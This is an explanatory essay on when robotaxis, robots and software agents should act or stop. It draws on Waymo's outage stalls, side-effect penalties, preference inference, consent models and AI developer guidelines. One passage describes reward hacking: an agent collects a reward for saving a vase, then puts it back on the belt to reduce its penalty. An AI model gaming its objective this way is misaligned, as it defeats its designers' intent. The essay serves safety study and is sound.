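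Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Waymo needed more people to answer requests, but the design was also at fault if a car had no good option when nobody answered.

A car that stalls in front of a fire engine may even count as doing harm, so stopping is not automatically innocent. On Woollard's account, an agent does harm when, roughly, an unbroken chain of positive facts links its behaviour to the harm, as when Bob pushes a boulder and it rolls onto Victor. Here the car drives into the junction and stands there, blocking the fire engine.

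In the months before Waymo won approval for commercial service in August 2023, San Francisco officials documented dozens of cases of driverless cars stopping unexpectedly and holding up traffic, according to Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. After the later power cut, Waymo promised a software update and agreed with city officials that emergency crews were having to move too many stalled cars.

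*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (Insurance Journal, 2025) reports that the California Department of Motor Vehicles said it was working on regulations, and that a former federal safety adviser called for rules requiring backup remote staff. From July 2026, a state law, AB 1777, lets emergency officials tell a company to keep its cars out of an area, and gives the company two minutes to pass the order on to the cars. In an earthquake, however, the order might not reach cars that have lost their phone signal.

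### What does "doing nothing" mean for a software agent?

Researchers who want to stop software agents from causing damage have to define inaction precisely. One approach rewards the agent for its task and penalises its *side effects*, meaning changes the task did not require. The programmer then needs a *baseline*, a state of the world to measure those changes against.

The simplest baseline is the world as it was when the agent started. But other people keep changing the world, and this baseline gives the agent a reason to stop them. An agent working near a sushi conveyor belt, for example, might prevent customers from taking the food. An *inaction baseline* compares the world with how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, so the agent has no reason to stop the customers.

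Victoria Krakovna and colleagues pointed out a flaw in penalizing an agent for departures from what would have happened if it had never acted. Suppose an agent earns a reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before the vase falls and breaks. Without the agent, the vase would have broken, so the agent can reduce its penalty by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment removes this incentive, because the vase is already safe when the agent considers putting it back.

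Penalties measured against inaction don't help when doing nothing is dangerous. On a winding road, a car whose software sends no steering commands will crash within seconds. A penalty for every difference from inaction would penalise the steering that keeps the passengers alive. A penalty only for results worse than inaction would permit nearly anything, because few results are worse than a crash. The programmer could use a safe stop at the roadside as the baseline instead, but the software would then have to recognise when a stop is safe, which Cruise's software failed to do.

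Rohin Shah and colleagues took a different approach in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019). People have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a machine can learn something about their wishes from the state of those surroundings. If a vase stands unbroken in a room that people cross every day, they have probably been walking around it. The algorithm infers which preferences would have led to the room's current state. In simple simulated worlds, an agent with an incomplete goal could use this method to avoid breaking a vase that nobody had mentioned.

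The more effort it took to preserve something, the stronger the evidence that people care about it. Suppose people are equally likely to care or not care about a vase, and it would survive a year with probability 0.9 if they cared and 0.1 if they did not. Finding it intact raises the probability that they care from 0.5 to 0.9. An old file on a shared drive survives whether or not anyone wants it, so its survival is almost no evidence that anyone does. The state of a collapsed building is an even worse guide to what people want, because nobody chose to leave it that way.

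### Consent that a program can check

A stricter approach is for an agent not to act on other people until they consent. Singh (2022), in *Consent as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, argues that anyone whom an agent's action might adversely affect should ideally agree to it first. Before posting a photo of Alice with her friends, for example, Alice's agent would need the friends' consent as well as hers.

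On Singh's account, consent is valid only if a person communicates it freely, is fit to decide, and has true beliefs about the relevant facts. Whoever asks must not mislead or dominate them. Clicking "accept" on a website often doesn't meet these conditions, because people can't tell how companies will combine and share their data and have no power to negotiate. Singh proposes a research programme rather than a working system.

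*Model and Mechanisms of Consent for Responsible Autonomy* (Apeiron, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2025) proposes a formal model for agents that records each consent as ⟨*G*, *R*, *N*, *g*, *t*⟩. *G* gives consent, *R* receives it, *N* is the set of terms they agree on, *g* is *R*'s stated goal, and *t* is the action.

1. It finds out who owns the resource that its action would affect.
2. If it owns the resource or already has consent for this action, it goes ahead.
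3. Otherwise it states its goal and negotiates with the owner.
4. If they agree on terms, the consent becomes active. If they do not, the action remains prohibited.
5. While the consent is active, the agent checks whether it has expired, whether either side has withdrawn, and whether anyone has broken the terms.

Apeiron and colleagues apply the model to Facebook's tag suggestions, a feature that suggested names for faces in photos and allegedly stored users' biometric data without their consent. In their version of the case, a user lets Facebook scan a photo to suggest a name. Her consent does not permit Facebook to store data about her face, because it covers only that action for that goal.

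The model assumes that the two sides can communicate. If a colleague is unreachable, an agent that follows it must leave her files alone, just as if she had refused. This is sensible for a routine tidy-up but not in an emergency, and the model has no equivalent of the legal defence of necessity. It does allow consent in advance, so the colleague could partly solve this by authorising the agent to move her files in an emergency.

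Apeiron and colleagues also assume, for simplicity, that each resource has a single owner, so their model does not cover Singh's group photo. They have not yet tried it in a real system or with users.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI revised its *Model Spec*, the published rules for its models, in 2025 to cover agents. The models should work within a scope that the user has agreed to, including which side effects are acceptable. They should take care over effects that are costly or hard to undo, and check with the user when necessary.

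The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 acknowledges that waiting for a human can waste a lot of time on a long task. It suggests that Claude post a question and keep working, or make choices that people can see and reverse. But it advises particular caution before destructive actions, because that is when a pause is most likely to be worth the delay.

Both companies want their models to avoid harming third parties, but Anthropic distinguishes more clearly between causing harm and allowing it. It asks Claude to take special responsibility for harm that Claude itself causes, and places many limits on intervening uninvited to prevent other harm. The better reasons for such limits are that a model may misread a situation it sees only through a few messages, and that it could repeat the same misjudgement in thousands of conversations. The usual defence, that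 people's lives are their own, does not apply to software.

Under both sets of rules, an agent that pauses to ask usually asks the user who gave it the task. This protects the user from unwelcome surprises but protects other people less, since the user cannot consent for them. Before deleting anything from a shared folder, the agent should therefore find out whose it is, as in Apeiron and colleagues' procedure, and ask that person.

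### Conditions for restraint

Stopping is a good default if the machine can stop somewhere safe for people as well as for itself. A delivery robot that halts on a wide pavement meets this condition, but a car that halts on a railway crossing does not. Engineers should work out in advance who might be behind, inside or underneath a stopped machine.

Restraint also makes sense when acting could do permanent damage and waiting would do little harm, as when deleting a colleague's old files can wait until they return on Monday. The case for restraint is stronger if the action would harm one person to help another, because the person who benefits cannot waive the victim's rights.

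Restraint is a poor default when harm is already under way and the machine is the only help nearby. If a robot has lost its connection and finds an unconscious man bleeding heavily from a limb, waiting for a medic's approval could cause harm as irreversible as any mistake the robot might make. The robot should apply a tourniquet if it has a clear view of the wound, and keep trying to reach a medic.

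Pausing to ask for help is useful only if someone can answer in time. Companies should test whether someone can when the whole fleet requests help at once and part of the phone network is down. They should also decide what each machine does if no answer comes. A car at a junction where the traffic lights are out can treat it as a four-way stop, but a car that has hit someone should stay still until a person has looked underneath. A software agent can skip the disputed step and finish the rest of the job.
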